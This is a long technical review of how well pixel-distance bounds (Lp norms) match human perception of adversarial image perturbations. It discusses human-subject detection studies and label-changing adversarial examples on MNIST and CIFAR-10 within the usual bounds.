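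A background pattern can make a similar pattern on top of it harder to see, which vision scientists call masking. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues summarise, the detection threshold was proportional to the background's luminance, its contrast and its similarity to the pattern. If one region has twice the luminance and twice the contrast of another, a similar pattern has to be four times as strong to be seen there. Other experiments found an effect in the same direction. *The spatial area of the normalization pool in early visual processing* reports that people needed more contrast to detect a pattern when the surrounding pattern had 40% contrast than when it had 15%. *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* demonstrates masking with patches of noise on a noisy background of the same fineness, where the patches look fainter as the background gets stronger.

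Adversarial images show the same effect. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (Cornelius, Das and colleagues, 2019) includes two photographs in which the attack changed values by up to 16 levels. It describes the noise as noticeable in a picture of an alp but not in one of a koala, although the koala's noise is larger by L2. This is the researchers' impression of two images, but a proper test supports it. For *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019), Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues made two adversarial versions of each of 80 photographs, one with noise spread evenly and one with noise only in complex regions. They showed 35 people each original for 5 seconds beside either a copy of itself or one of the altered versions, and asked whether the two pictures were identical.

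Participants answered "identical" much more often when the noise was confined to complex regions. They nearly always gave that answer for true copies, so they were not just guessing. An attack restricted to part of an image generally has to change the pixels there more, so the noise that people missed more often may have had the larger maximum difference.

### Changing one photograph in ten directions

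These effects suggest that a pixel distance will match human vision badly, but they don't show how badly. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020) sought to measure the mismatch in *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* by finding the just noticeable difference in several directions. A direction is a fixed pattern of changes, v, that the experimenter can make stronger or weaker. The viewer sees x + av, where x is the original photograph, and the experimenter looks for the value of a at which the change becomes noticeable.

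If a distance measured visibility perfectly, every image with a just noticeable change would lie at the same distance from the original, whatever the direction of the change. Sen and colleagues therefore divided the largest of these distances by the smallest to get a ratio, κ (kappa), which would be 1 for a perfect measure. Calculating κ does not require choosing a bound, epsilon, so a bad choice of epsilon cannot be the reason for a poor result.

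They used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 × 299 pixels, and ten directions. Eight were artificial patterns that moved each chosen value by one level per step, upwards if it was dark and downwards if it was bright:

- one red value, either at the centre or at a random place (two directions)
- 288 values, as scattered red dots, as scattered dots in all three colours, as red values around the animal's eyes, or as a central rectangle of 8 × 12 pixels (four directions)
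- a central square of 101 × 101 pixels
- the whole image

The other two directions came from real attacks: the fast gradient sign method and the repeated version that Mądry and colleagues made standard.

Participants pressed a key to strengthen the change and stopped when they first noticed a difference. They could also step back, as far as the original image. In the artificial directions, they could give up if they saw nothing after 128 steps. Four extra trials checked their attention by switching to a very noisy picture at step 20. Of 68 people recruited online, 42 stopped between steps 18 and 22 in all four trials, and the researchers excluded the rest.

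The table gives κ for each photograph. It uses the median threshold in each direction and leaves out the trials in which people gave up. L3 is the general distance formula with p = 3.

| Measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 73,853 | 49,559 | 46,460 |
| L2 | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| L3 | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| L-infinity | 14.0 | 14.3 | 14.0 |
| L2 between a network's internal representations | 512 | 683 | 381 |

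The paper gives the macaw's L1 as 499,559, but its other figures imply 49,559, so the extra digit is probably a misprint. The ratios for SSIM, a formula meant to follow human judgements of image quality, were above 11,000 for all three photographs.

A κ of 14 for maximum pixel difference means that people noticed a change in one direction at a fourteenth of the size they needed to notice one in another. A single bound low enough to exclude visible changes in the first direction therefore also excludes a wide range of invisible changes in the second.

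Sen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mismatch between the bound and what people can see. In a type I error, people cannot see the change, but it falls outside the bound, so the defender never tests for it. In their example, the colours are changed in the small central rectangle of the cat image. The usual bound is 8, the classifier's label switches to "lynx" at 20, and people do not notice the change until 35. Changes from 20 to 34 therefore fool the classifier without people noticing, and a test limited to the usual bound does not cover them.

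In a type II error, people can see a change that falls within the bound. With the fast gradient sign method, people noticed the change to the panda at a maximum difference of 4, half the bound of 8. A defender who assumes that changes of up to 8 are invisible puts some effort into stopping attacks that a watchful person would catch.

An earlier version of the paper, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), gives more of the individual thresholds, which show the effects of colour and position. On the panda, people noticed scattered dots at a median of 57.5 levels when only the red values changed and at 31 when all three colours did. On the cat, they noticed changes to 288 red values at 62 levels when the changes were scattered and at 37 when they were around the eyes. At any given level, both cat patterns change the same number of values by the same amount,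 so every distance in the L1, L2, L3 family gives them the same size and cannot explain why people noticed the changes around the eyes much sooner.

In the panda image, changing more of the picture made the change harder to see. People noticed a change to the large central square at 6 levels, but a change to the whole image only at 9.5. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the animal's black-and-white coat.

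### How much the result depends on the design

Three photographs are too few to estimate κ for a typical image. The small number of directions matters less, because adding a direction can raise the ratio between the largest and smallest distances but never lower it. The ten directions therefore give a lower bound on the ratio for these three photographs, apart from errors in measuring the thresholds.

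A more serious objection is to the choice of directions. A realistic attack is unlikely to consist of making one pixel slightly redder, yet the single-value directions produce the very large ratios for L1 and L2. For the panda, the L2 distance at the threshold is 9.5 × √268,203, or about 4,920, for the whole image and 31 × √288, or about 526, for the scattered dots in all three colours. Their ratio is about 9, far below the published 143. Without the single-value directions, the full L2 ratio would be at least 9, but it might be lower than the 14 for L-infinity.

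The result for L-infinity holds without the single-value directions. On the panda, the threshold is 57.5 for the scattered red dots and 4 for the fast gradient sign method, a ratio of about 14. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that L-infinity fits human vision badly on these pictures, and much weaker evidence that it fits better than L2.

The mismatch also shrinks if the comparison includes only changes that cover the whole picture, as ordinary adversarial noise does. The panda's thresholds are then 4 for the fast gradient sign method and 9.5 for the artificial whole-image pattern, a ratio of 2.4. κ therefore overstates the error for someone comparing similar kinds of noise, although an attacker who can choose where to put the change still has the full range available.

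Many answers are also missing because participants gave up in 13.2% of all trials, including about half of those with a single changed value. Leaving these trials out removes the people who found the change hardest to see, which makes the thresholds too low. Sen and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation, counting anyone who gave up as never noticing and using the first quartile, the level at which a quarter of the participants had noticed. The ratio for L-infinity rose to between 17 and 24. L3 had ratios of 20.3 for the panda, 5.7 for the macaw and 7.6 for the cat. It did better than L-infinity on two of the three photographs under both methods.

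The thresholds may be too low for another reason. The panda's ratios imply that the people who reported seeing a single changed red value did so at a change of about 35 levels. That is surprisingly sensitive for one value out of 268,203, and some of them may have stopped because they expected to see something by then. The attention checks would not have caught this, because they tested whether people noticed a large change, and no trial left the picture unaltered throughout.

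Finally, participants saw the original first and could return to it at any time. Switching back and forth between two aligned pictures makes small differences flicker, which makes them easy to see. This setup is fairly close to that of a voter comparing two bubbles on a ballot, though the voter can't lay one bubble over the other. It doesn't represent someone seeing an altered wallpaper for the first time, which Sen and colleagues list as a limitation.

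### Judging a picture without its original

Two newer experiments showed people one picture at a time. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people to judge 50 bird photographs each. Every photograph had five versions, one unaltered and four with adversarial noise at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants first saw examples of strong and very weak noise. They almost always missed the weakest noise, but recognised the altered pictures more than half the time at 4/255 and more than 80% of the time at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that noise of 8/255 may be too easy to notice for an attack to count as truly successful.

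Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found much lower detection rates in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*. Their participants labelled 50 pictures, half of them altered, as "perturbed" or "clean". At 16/255, they flagged 42% of the altered pictures and correctly accepted 98% of the clean ones. At 8/255, they flagged 27.4% and accepted 93.1%. At twice the bound used in the bird survey, the detection rate in this test was about half as high.

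The 42% detection rate at 16/255 understates how well people can see the change, because viewers who flag only 2% of clean pictures are waiting until they feel sure. Researchers separate this caution from the ability to see a difference with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"). They convert the detection rate and the false-alarm rate into positions on the standard normal curve and subtract the second from the first. This gives −0.20 − (−2.05) = 1.85 at 16/255 and −0.60 − (−1.48) = 0.88 at 8/255. A d′ of 0 would mean that people could not tell altered pictures from clean ones.

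Under the usual assumptions, viewers with these scores would correctly pick the altered picture out of a pair about 90% of the time at 16/255 and 73% at 8/255. This conversion is rough because it treats the average of ten groups as one viewer, but people in this test clearly saw something at both bounds. The 42% rate is still the more useful figure for a viewer who will complain only when certain.

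A second test by Zhao and colleagues shows how much the pattern of noise matters when the bound stays the same. Ten people each saw 40 pictures, ten for each of four kinds of noise, all at 16/255. The researchers told them that half the pictures were altered, although all of them were, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. People picked 84% of the pictures with one kind of noise, 54% with another, and 32% and 30% with the remaining two. Because everyone had to pick half the pictures, these percentages are relative rankings rather than detection rates. Even so, maximum pixel difference cannot explain the large gap between 84% and 30%.

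Some recent papers no longer treat the bound as proof that people cannot see the change. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes its changes of 8/255 as small but "not strictly imperceptible", because a minority are visible on close inspection. *RAID* (2025) does not claim that its perturbations are invisible to people, and notes that a good score on LPIPS, a learned measure of image difference, would not show that they are invisible either.

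### Why the tests disagree

The table compares these results with two others. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 people looked at pairs of face photographs and said which one was altered, or that both were the same. In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020), 130 people viewed pictures one at a time and said whether each was "natural and realistic".

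| Test | What the viewer could compare | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sen and colleagues | The original, by stepping back and forth | Noise on the panda noticed at 4/255 |
| *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* | The original, side by side | Chance level at 4/255; 60.8% correct at 8/255 |
| Redgrave and Czajka | Other versions of the same bird, unlabelled | Over 80% detected at 8/255 |
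| Zhao and colleagues | Nothing | 27.4% detected at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255 |
| *Adversarial Camouflage* | Nothing | 22.7% judged not natural or realistic at 16/255 |

People can generally spot a change more easily when they have the original image, because without it they have to decide whether graininess came from an attack, a cheap camera or file compression.

Participants in the bird survey had some reference even though they judged single pictures, which may explain why they did better than the face study's participants did with pairs. Each set of 50 pictures contained ten photographs in five versions, so people saw the same bird repeatedly and could remember how the cleanest version looked. They had also seen in advance what noise of 8/255 looks like.

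People also tend to flag pictures more readily when many of them are altered, as 40 of the 50 were in the bird survey. Someone who answered "altered" every time would have scored 100% at every bound. The participants did not do this, since they nearly always accepted pictures at 1/255, but the high share of altered pictures could still have raised the rates. In real use, the share is usually tiny, and most viewers aren't looking for noise.

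The answers viewers are allowed to give also affect the score. In the face study, someone who was unsure could say that both pictures were the same, which always counted as a mistake when one was altered. A cautious viewer would so score worse than someone who guessed between the two pictures. The wording of the question matters too, because someone may find a picture natural and realistic but still say, if asked, that it had been altered.

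The studies also used different noise, pictures and screens. For example, *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) showed people one picture at a time, as Zhao and colleagues did, but its eight participants took only 11.5% and 19.2% of the pictures from two pixel-noise attacks for originals. They accepted 91.5% of the clean pictures, so they were not rejecting everything. Because so many things vary at once, these studies cannot show how much of the difference comes from the missing original alone. Measuring that would take an experiment in which the same people judge the same noise with and without the original.

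### Running a test

The tester should first match the conditions the real viewer will have. If that viewer has the original or a near-identical copy, participants should see pairs in shuffled order and choose the altered picture, with no option to answer "same". If the viewer has nothing to compare with, participants should see single pictures, and nobody should see two versions of the same picture. Participants should be able to zoom in only if the real viewer can.

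The altered pictures should come from the attacks that matter for the application, at several strengths on both sides of the proposed bound. The tester should include dark, smooth and heavily textured scenes and report results for each separately, because an average can hide a group of pictures in which everybody sees the noise. Participants should see the files as the classifier would receive them, after rounding to 8 bits. The tester can fix the screen, lighting and viewing distance in a laboratory, and can at least fix the picture size and exclude phones in an online study.

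For single pictures, Fazlija and colleagues have a procedure that others can reuse. Each participant first has to read five colour-vision plates correctly and pick out the edited picture in at least five of six practice pairs. The main part has 50 clean pictures, 50 altered ones and six hidden attention checks, and anyone who fails two of the checks is excluded. After these filters, the researchers could use the answers of 74 of the 128 people they invited to the first experiment.

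Participants rate each picture from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real") instead of answering yes or no, so mild suspicion counts less than certainty. The ratings need to be compared with those for clean pictures, which averaged only 0.92 in the first experiment, so a score of 0.9 for altered pictures would have been excellent. Fazlija and colleagues estimate from their first three experiments that about 50 usable participants are enough for a stable average.

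The analysis has to show that altered and clean pictures look alike. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because imprecise measurements in a small or careless study will often produce that result. Fazlija and colleagues therefore use an equivalence test. They decide in advance how large a difference would be negligible, in this case 0.2 rating points, and accept the attack as unnoticeable only if the data rule out a larger difference in either direction.

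Suppose that altered pictures score 0.1 points lower than clean ones. If the standard error is 0.1, the difference is not significant in an ordinary test. But the 90% confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.26, so the difference could well exceed 0.2, and the attack fails the equivalence test. If the standard error is 0.05, the interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.18 and the attack passes, even though the difference is now significant in an ordinary test.

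In tests with pairs of images, the tester plots the share of correct answers against the strength of the change. The threshold is often set at the strength where people answer correctly 75% of the time, halfway between guessing and a perfect score. This is the just noticeable difference for that picture and that kind of noise. It describes an average observer, so roughly half of people will notice a weaker change.

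If the application requires that hardly anyone notices the change, the tester needs to measure the thresholds of the most sensitive viewers, and needs enough participants to include some of them. Even if none of 50 participants notices a change, up to about 6% of all viewers could still notice it, at the usual 95% confidence level.

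## Checking whether the change alters the correct label: handwritten digits

The usual bound of 0.3 for MNIST digits makes sense only if people can still read the original digit after any change it allows. If a bound is too large, some images within it show a different digit. A model that keeps its original answer for those images is wrong, but the standard test of robust accuracy counts the answer as right.

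*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) introduced the term "invariance-based adversarial example" for an image altered so that its correct label changes but the model's response does not. The definition set no limit on the size of the change. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues added a limit because attacks on a model's final label are trivial without one. For example, an attacker could replace a picture of an 8 with a picture of any other digit that the model misreads as an 8.

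### Two kinds of error

Let f(x) be the model's label for an image x, and O(x) the correct label. O stands for "oracle", in practice a group of people, who may also answer that the image shows no digit at all. Suppose the model labels x correctly, so f(x) = O(x), and an attacker produces a changed image x* within the bound, so ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε. The changed image is

- a sensitivity-based adversarial example if f(x*) ≠ f(x)
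- an invariance-based adversarial example if f(x*) = f(x) but O(x*) is a different digit from O(x).

The first definition does not mention O(x*). It relies on the assumption that no change within the bound alters the correct label. Whether that is true depends on the distance from x to the nearest image with a different correct label, which Tramèr and colleagues write as

ε*(x) = the smallest ‖Δ‖ for which O(x + Δ) is a different digit.

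The assumption holds if ε is smaller than ε*(x) for every image. If ε is larger for some images, the usual test penalises a model for giving the right answer on them.

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, distinguish two measures of robust error that give different results when a perturbation changes the correct label. Let f be the classifier, O(x) the correct label of x, and x the original input. The "constant in the ball" error is the probability that some z within the bound has f(z) ≠ O(x), and the "exact in the ball" error is the probability that some such z has f(z) ≠ O(z). Their example is a rule that labels a string of bits by whether the number of ones is odd or even. Flipping one bit always changes the correct label, so if an attacker may flip a bit, even the correct rule has an error of 100% on the first measure, but its error on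 the second is zero. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) describes the limiting case in which the bound covers every possible input. The classifier with the lowest error on the first measure then always gives the same answer.

Researchers mostly use the first measure because it requires only one label per test image, which the dataset already supplies, whereas the second requires the correct label of every image within the bound.

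Testing for only one kind of error can miss the other completely. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the digit study, shows this with an artificial task. Points lie on one of two spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, in a space of 500 dimensions. A classifier that measures each point's distance from the centre but ignores ten of the dimensions still gets almost every test point right. One attack, which works only from the outer sphere, moves some of a point's length into the ignored dimensions, so the classifier labels it "inner" although it is still on the outer sphere. The other, which works only from the inner sphere, adds length in the ignored dimensions until the point is on the outer sphere, but the classifier still labels it "inner".

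### Why no single bound prevents both errors

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the correct labels if every image is closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different label. Maximum pixel difference is badly misaligned on digits. Gilmer and colleagues' background attack changed some pixels by far more than 0.4 and left the digit readable, whereas a well-chosen change of 0.4 can turn one digit into another.

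The argument about bounds then takes four steps.

1. Let x₂ be the nearest image to x with a different correct label. Its distance from x is ε*(x).
2. If the distance is misaligned at x, there is another image, x₁, that has the same correct label as x but is farther away than x₂.
3. A bound smaller than ε*(x) excludes both images. Training within that bound puts no requirement on the model's answer for x₁, so the model may be too sensitive there.
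4. A bound larger than ε*(x) includes x₂. Training within that bound pushes the model to give x₂ the label of x, which is wrong.

Any bound wide enough to protect x₁ also covers x₂. Using a different bound for each image would not remove this conflict, because x₁ and x₂ are neighbours of the same image.

The argument is about a way of training and testing models. A classifier that matched people's labels everywhere would make neither of the two errors, but it would score badly on the usual test at a wide bound because it would change its answer at x₂.

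Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding an aligned distance, which would remedy this problem, is as hard as solving the classification task itself. With an aligned distance for digits, someone could collect one labelled example of each of the ten digits and give any new image the label of the closest example. If the new image is a 7, alignment guarantees that the example 7 is closer than the other nine, so the label is always correct. Conversely, someone with a perfect classifier could construct an aligned distance by setting the distance between two images to 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it does not.

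The lemma covers only perfect alignment. A distance that put fewer images in the wrong order than maximum pixel difference does could still be useful, and the lemma does not establish how hard it would be to build one.

### What 0.3 and 0.4 allow on a digit

In MNIST digits, the ink has pixel values close to 1 and the background has values close to 0. If each pixel can change by up to 0.4, an attacker can draw a new stroke at a brightness of about 0.4 and fade the existing ink to about 0.6. The two then differ by only about 0.2, and a person may read them as parts of one digit, so that a 3 becomes an 8. With a bound of 0.3, the new stroke reaches about 0.3 and the existing ink stays at about 0.7 or above. The difference is then at least about 0.4, which makes the new stroke easier to dismiss as a smudge.

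Jacobsen and colleagues describe a simple classifier that discards such strokes. It turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white, then passes the result to a neural network. This barely affects its accuracy on ordinary digits and removes most changes smaller than 0.5, so the classifier does very well on the usual test. But this step can make two images that people read as a 1 and a 4 identical, so the classifier must give them the same label.

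### The test with 40 people

Tramèr and colleagues measured how often a change within the bound alters people's answers. For each test image, their program rotates, shifts, shears and resizes training images of other digits, then picks one that is similar to the test image. It then moves every pixel of the test image towards the chosen image as far as the bound allows. A second version changes as few pixels as possible by grouping the differing pixels into clusters and keeping only those that seem to matter. Its successful images differed from the originals in 25.9 of 784 pixels on average. Neither version uses the model under attack, so the same images can test any model.

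One of the researchers also altered 50 random test images by hand, in an editor that enforced the bound. Forty people then labelled 100 images each, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of people agreed on a label other than the original.

| Images | L-infinity bound | Share whose label people changed |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | None | 0% |
| Automated, few pixels changed | None | 55% |
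| Automated | 0.3 | 21% |
| Made by hand | 0.3 | 26% |
| Automated | 0.4 | 37% |
| Made by hand | 0.4 | 88% |

Everyone gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% of people agreed on each of the other two.

The figures for the automated images probably follow a looser rule than 70% agreement. In what appears to be the same experiment at 0.3, Jacobsen and colleagues report that people agreed on a new label for 14 of the 100 images and on the original label for 74. The 21% therefore seems to count every image for which the most common answer changed. The 88% for hand-made images follows the 70% rule, so the gap between automated and hand-made images at 0.4 may be wider than the table shows.

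At a bound of 0.4, the program missed more than half of the label changes that a person with an editor could produce, so finding few label changes with an automated search does not show that a bound is safe.

### How the models answered

Tramèr and colleagues then gave the successful images to several models. The table shows each model's score on the usual test, which counts the original label as correct. It also shows how often the model agreed with people on the images that people had labeled differently from the original. There were 21 of these images at 0.3 and 37 at 0.4, all from the automated attack. ABS and Binary ABS are the models from *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. Binary ABS first rounds pixels to black or white.

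| Model | Usual test at 0.3 | Agreement with people at 0.3 | Usual test at 0.4 | Agreement with people at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| Mądry and colleagues' training at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| Binary ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |

The two models with the best scores on the usual test matched people's answers least often. Agreement is higher at 0.4 than at 0.3 because a larger change is more likely to alter the model's answer as well.

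The comparison with the undefended network depends on which version of the study is used. On the images with few changed pixels, the undefended network agreed with people 54% of the time in the 2019 version and 80% of the time in the 2020 version, while the scores of the five robust models stayed the same. Two of those five scored 56% and 58%, slightly above the undefended network's 2019 score and far below its 2020 score. The undefended network also got about half of the changed digits wrong at 0.4, so robust training cannot be the only cause of these errors.

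Better evidence comes from networks that differed only in their training. Tramèr and colleagues trained one architecture with L-infinity bounds from 0 to 0.4, and the networks agreed with people less often as the bound rose. Even training at small bounds made the network worse on these images than no robust training. The effect also appeared above the training bound, where the training gave little protection. A network trained at 0.2 scored only 6% on the usual test at 0.3, yet it was more likely than an undefended network to keep the old label on label-changing images at 0.3 and above.

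### A correct certificate with a misleading reading

Certificates have the same problem. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, trained digit classifiers to make certificates easier to compute. Their method starts with the range of values the bound allows for each pixel, such as 0 to 0.4 for a black one. From these ranges, it calculates the range of values each layer of the network could produce, and finally a lower limit on how far the recorded label's score exceeds each other score. If all these limits are positive, no image within the bound can change the model's answer.

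For their best model at a bound of 0.4, this procedure failed to certify 12.06% of test images and certified the other 88% or so. Zhang and colleagues describe the 12.06% as a guaranteed upper bound on the test error under any L-infinity perturbation of that size. Tramèr and colleagues give the model's certified accuracy as at least 87%, and they ran the pre-trained model on their own images at 0.4.

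On all 100 automated images, including those that had not changed people's answers, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, as the certificate would lead one to expect. It matched people's labels only 63% of the time, or 60% according to the paper's introduction. On the 50 hand-made images, it matched people's labels 12% of the time, about as often as a random guess among ten digits. A model that never changed its answer would have scored about the same as this one on each set, since people had changed their label for 37% of the automated images and 88% of the hand-made ones.

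The proof correctly establishes that for at least 87% of test images x with recorded label y, f(x′) = y for every x′ within 0.4 of x. This means the model's answers are correct only if y is still the correct label of every x′. The proof does not assume this, and the test with people shows that it is false for most digits at 0.4. In Gourdeau and colleagues' terms, the certificate limits the "constant in the ball" error, while a guarantee of correct answers would have to limit the "exact in the ball" error.

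If somebody can turn an image with a certificate into a different digit within the bound, the certificate guarantees that the model will mislabel the result. At least 87% of test images have certificates, and the hand-made attack succeeded on 88% of a random sample of 50, so at least 75% of test images should both have a certificate and be vulnerable to the attack. The model can then give correct answers throughout the bound for at most about 25% of test images. Allowing for sampling error raises this limit to about 37%, which is still far below the 87% with certificates.

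### Why ordinary test images hid the problem

The certified model got about 98% of ordinary digits right, even though it ignores real differences between digits. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the way the dataset was prepared. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so the dataset contains few or no images like the ones in the attack. A model can then rely on features that predict the label within the dataset and are very hard to change, but do not determine which digit people see. One example is the number of bright pixels, which is a fairly good indicator of an 8 in MNIST and remains one under noise of 0.4.

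An artificial task makes the point exact. The correct label is the sign of one feature, which is always +0.5 or −0.5. A second feature is always +1 or −1 and has almost nothing to do with the label outside the dataset, where its sign might match the label 50.5% of the time. In the cleaned-up dataset, it matches 99% of the time. A classifier that uses only the second feature is therefore 99% accurate on the dataset. Measured against the original labels, it keeps that score under any change of up to 0.99, because such a change cannot reverse the second feature's sign. But a change of just over 0.5 to the first feature reverses the correct label, so an attacker allowed changes of up to 0.99 can make this classifier wrong every time.

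This suggests a remedy called data augmentation, which varies the training images in ways that should not affect the label. Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the digits during training before adding the adversarial noise. High scores on the usual test became harder to reach as the bound grew, as should happen if the wider bound contains images of other digits. The resulting models also agreed with people more often on the label-changing images, but those trained at large bounds still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

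### Later attempts at a repair

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, trained networks on both kinds of adversarial example. They used the same architecture as Mądry and colleagues and tested the networks on 100 of the hand-made images from the earlier study. The table gives the results. The sensitivity-based attack used a bound of 0.3.

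| Training | Unaltered digits | Sensitivity-based examples | Invariance-based examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| With sensitivity-based examples | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| With both kinds at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

The first two rows confirm the trade-off, and the third is a compromise. Rauter and colleagues calculate that training on both kinds of example gives the best overall score when invariance-based examples make up 43% to 90% of the attacks. Adding invariance-based examples only after ordinary or robust training had finished worked less well.

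The labels for the extra training images had to come from people. Ten people labelled 500 of the automatically generated images, and an ordinary network retrained on those labels kept an accuracy of 95.0% on unaltered digits. When the same network was retrained on labels from the image-generating program, its accuracy fell to 7.9%. Relying on human labels makes the approach expensive, and the 500 images in the experiment cover a tiny part of the changes that a bound of 0.3 allows.

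Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, use the model's own predictions in place of human labels. They generate changes that should preserve the label with one procedure and changes that may alter it with another, and let the model partly change its answer for the second group. They developed this method for photographs.

Other researchers have kept the usual form of training but given each image its own bound. Jacobsen and colleagues had already found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others, and suggested that one radius for a whole dataset may be hard to justify. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) sets a separate radius for each training image, aiming to keep all images within that radius in the same class. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) gives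 a geometric explanation of the benefit. If two images with different labels are close together, large radii around them create overlapping regions, and no classifier can assign both labels to an image in the overlap. Using a small radius for every image avoids this but gives up protection for images that are far from any other class.

*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) formalizes this idea by requiring a model to keep its label constant around an image only as far as the best possible classifier does. That classifier is unknown, so nobody can calculate the radius directly from data, and the paper proposes a substitute. Using a separate radius for each image can stop training from forcing wrong answers on images near a class boundary. But a radius that stops at the nearest different digit still excludes many legible versions of the original.

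### How much the digit results prove

MNIST is an unusually simple test. Jacobsen and colleagues call it a poor choice for most research on adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues used it because it was the only image collection on which models had become strongly robust. The most striking results also all come from a bound of 0.4, which allows a change of 102 grey levels, almost 13 times as much as 8/255. The digit experiments alone therefore do not show that a change of 8/255 alters the correct label of a photograph.

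The result at 0.3 is weaker but affects more research, because researchers still used that bound in 2026. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) reports certificates at 0.2 for digit models trained at 0.3. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) compared several training methods at 0.3 and found that all of them reached certified accuracies of about 93% to 94%. They concluded that the methods had probably hit a performance barrier and that only large improvements would be worth reporting.

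The hand-made images suggest that a higher score may not be an improvement. People changed their label for 26% of those images at 0.3. If that rate holds for the whole test set, a model with certificates for 94% of images must give a wrong answer somewhere within the bound for at least 20% of them, though sampling error could bring this down to about 10%. A model that followed people's labels everywhere could have certificates for at most about 74% of images, about 20 points below the current best models.

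## Checking whether the change alters the correct label: photographs

On the 0-to-255 scale, the MNIST bound of 0.3 lets each pixel change by about 76 levels. The customary bounds for photographs are much smaller, at 8 levels on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet. Even at these sizes, noise computed against a very robust network sometimes changes what people see, though noise computed against an ordinary network rarely does.

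Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) gave an early warning about Lp-norms in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*. They ran one study each for L0, L2 and L-infinity, with 399 participants in all, using CIFAR-10 photographs and MNIST digits. One group saw unaltered images, another saw ordinary adversarial versions, and a third saw versions designed to mislead people as well as the model. Each participant picked one of ten labels for each of 25 images. The groups were separate, so no participant could rely on a memory of the original image.

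People often gave the specially designed images a different label, even though the changes were within limits used in earlier papers. In the digit study, changing about 4% of the pixels reduced people's accuracy to 3%. The L-infinity limit was 25/255, about three times the usual CIFAR-10 bound of 8/255, which that study did not test. Sharif and colleagues also point out that their result is about what a limit permits. A published attack within the same limit may still produce harmless-looking noise, because it was not designed to find changes that mislead people.

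### What people saw at 8/255

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues report the main test at the usual bound in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that scored 93.68% on unaltered photographs and 73.71% under AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that RobustBench uses for its rankings. The second score was almost three points above the previous record. The classifier was still the most robust of the 18 CIFAR-10 models that Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli compared in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026).

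The model got 2,629 of the 10,000 test images wrong under attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, labelled the attacked versions. Each rater chose one of the ten classes and reported low or high confidence. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions.

Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. They called the other 727 images invalid. In 39% of these, most raters saw the same wrong class as the model. For example, the attack had added what looked like parts of a bird, a deer or a dog. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

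| What happened under attack | Test images |
|---|---|
| The model kept the original label | 7,371 |
| The model was wrong, and the image still fitted its label | 1,902 |
| The model was wrong, and most people saw the same wrong class | about 284 |
| The model was wrong, and the image showed no clear object | about 443 |

A change of 8/255 can therefore alter the correct label of a photograph, at least for tiny pictures and this model. It clearly replaced one class with another in nearly 3% of the test set and made the original class unrecognisable in about another 4%. The usual test counts all 727 of these images as the model's mistakes. Without them, the model's score is 7,371 out of 9,273, or 79.49%.

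The same problem can affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse altered by the weaker ten-step attack they used to train their models, and it could pass for either a horse or a dog. Training on that image with the label "horse" teaches the model to ignore a difference that people can see.

### How far to trust the human score

On average, the three people gave the original label to about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would get the other 7,371 right, which gives an overall human score of 90.46%. GPT-4 gave the original label to 44% of the same 2,629 images, which gives 85.31% overall under the same assumption.

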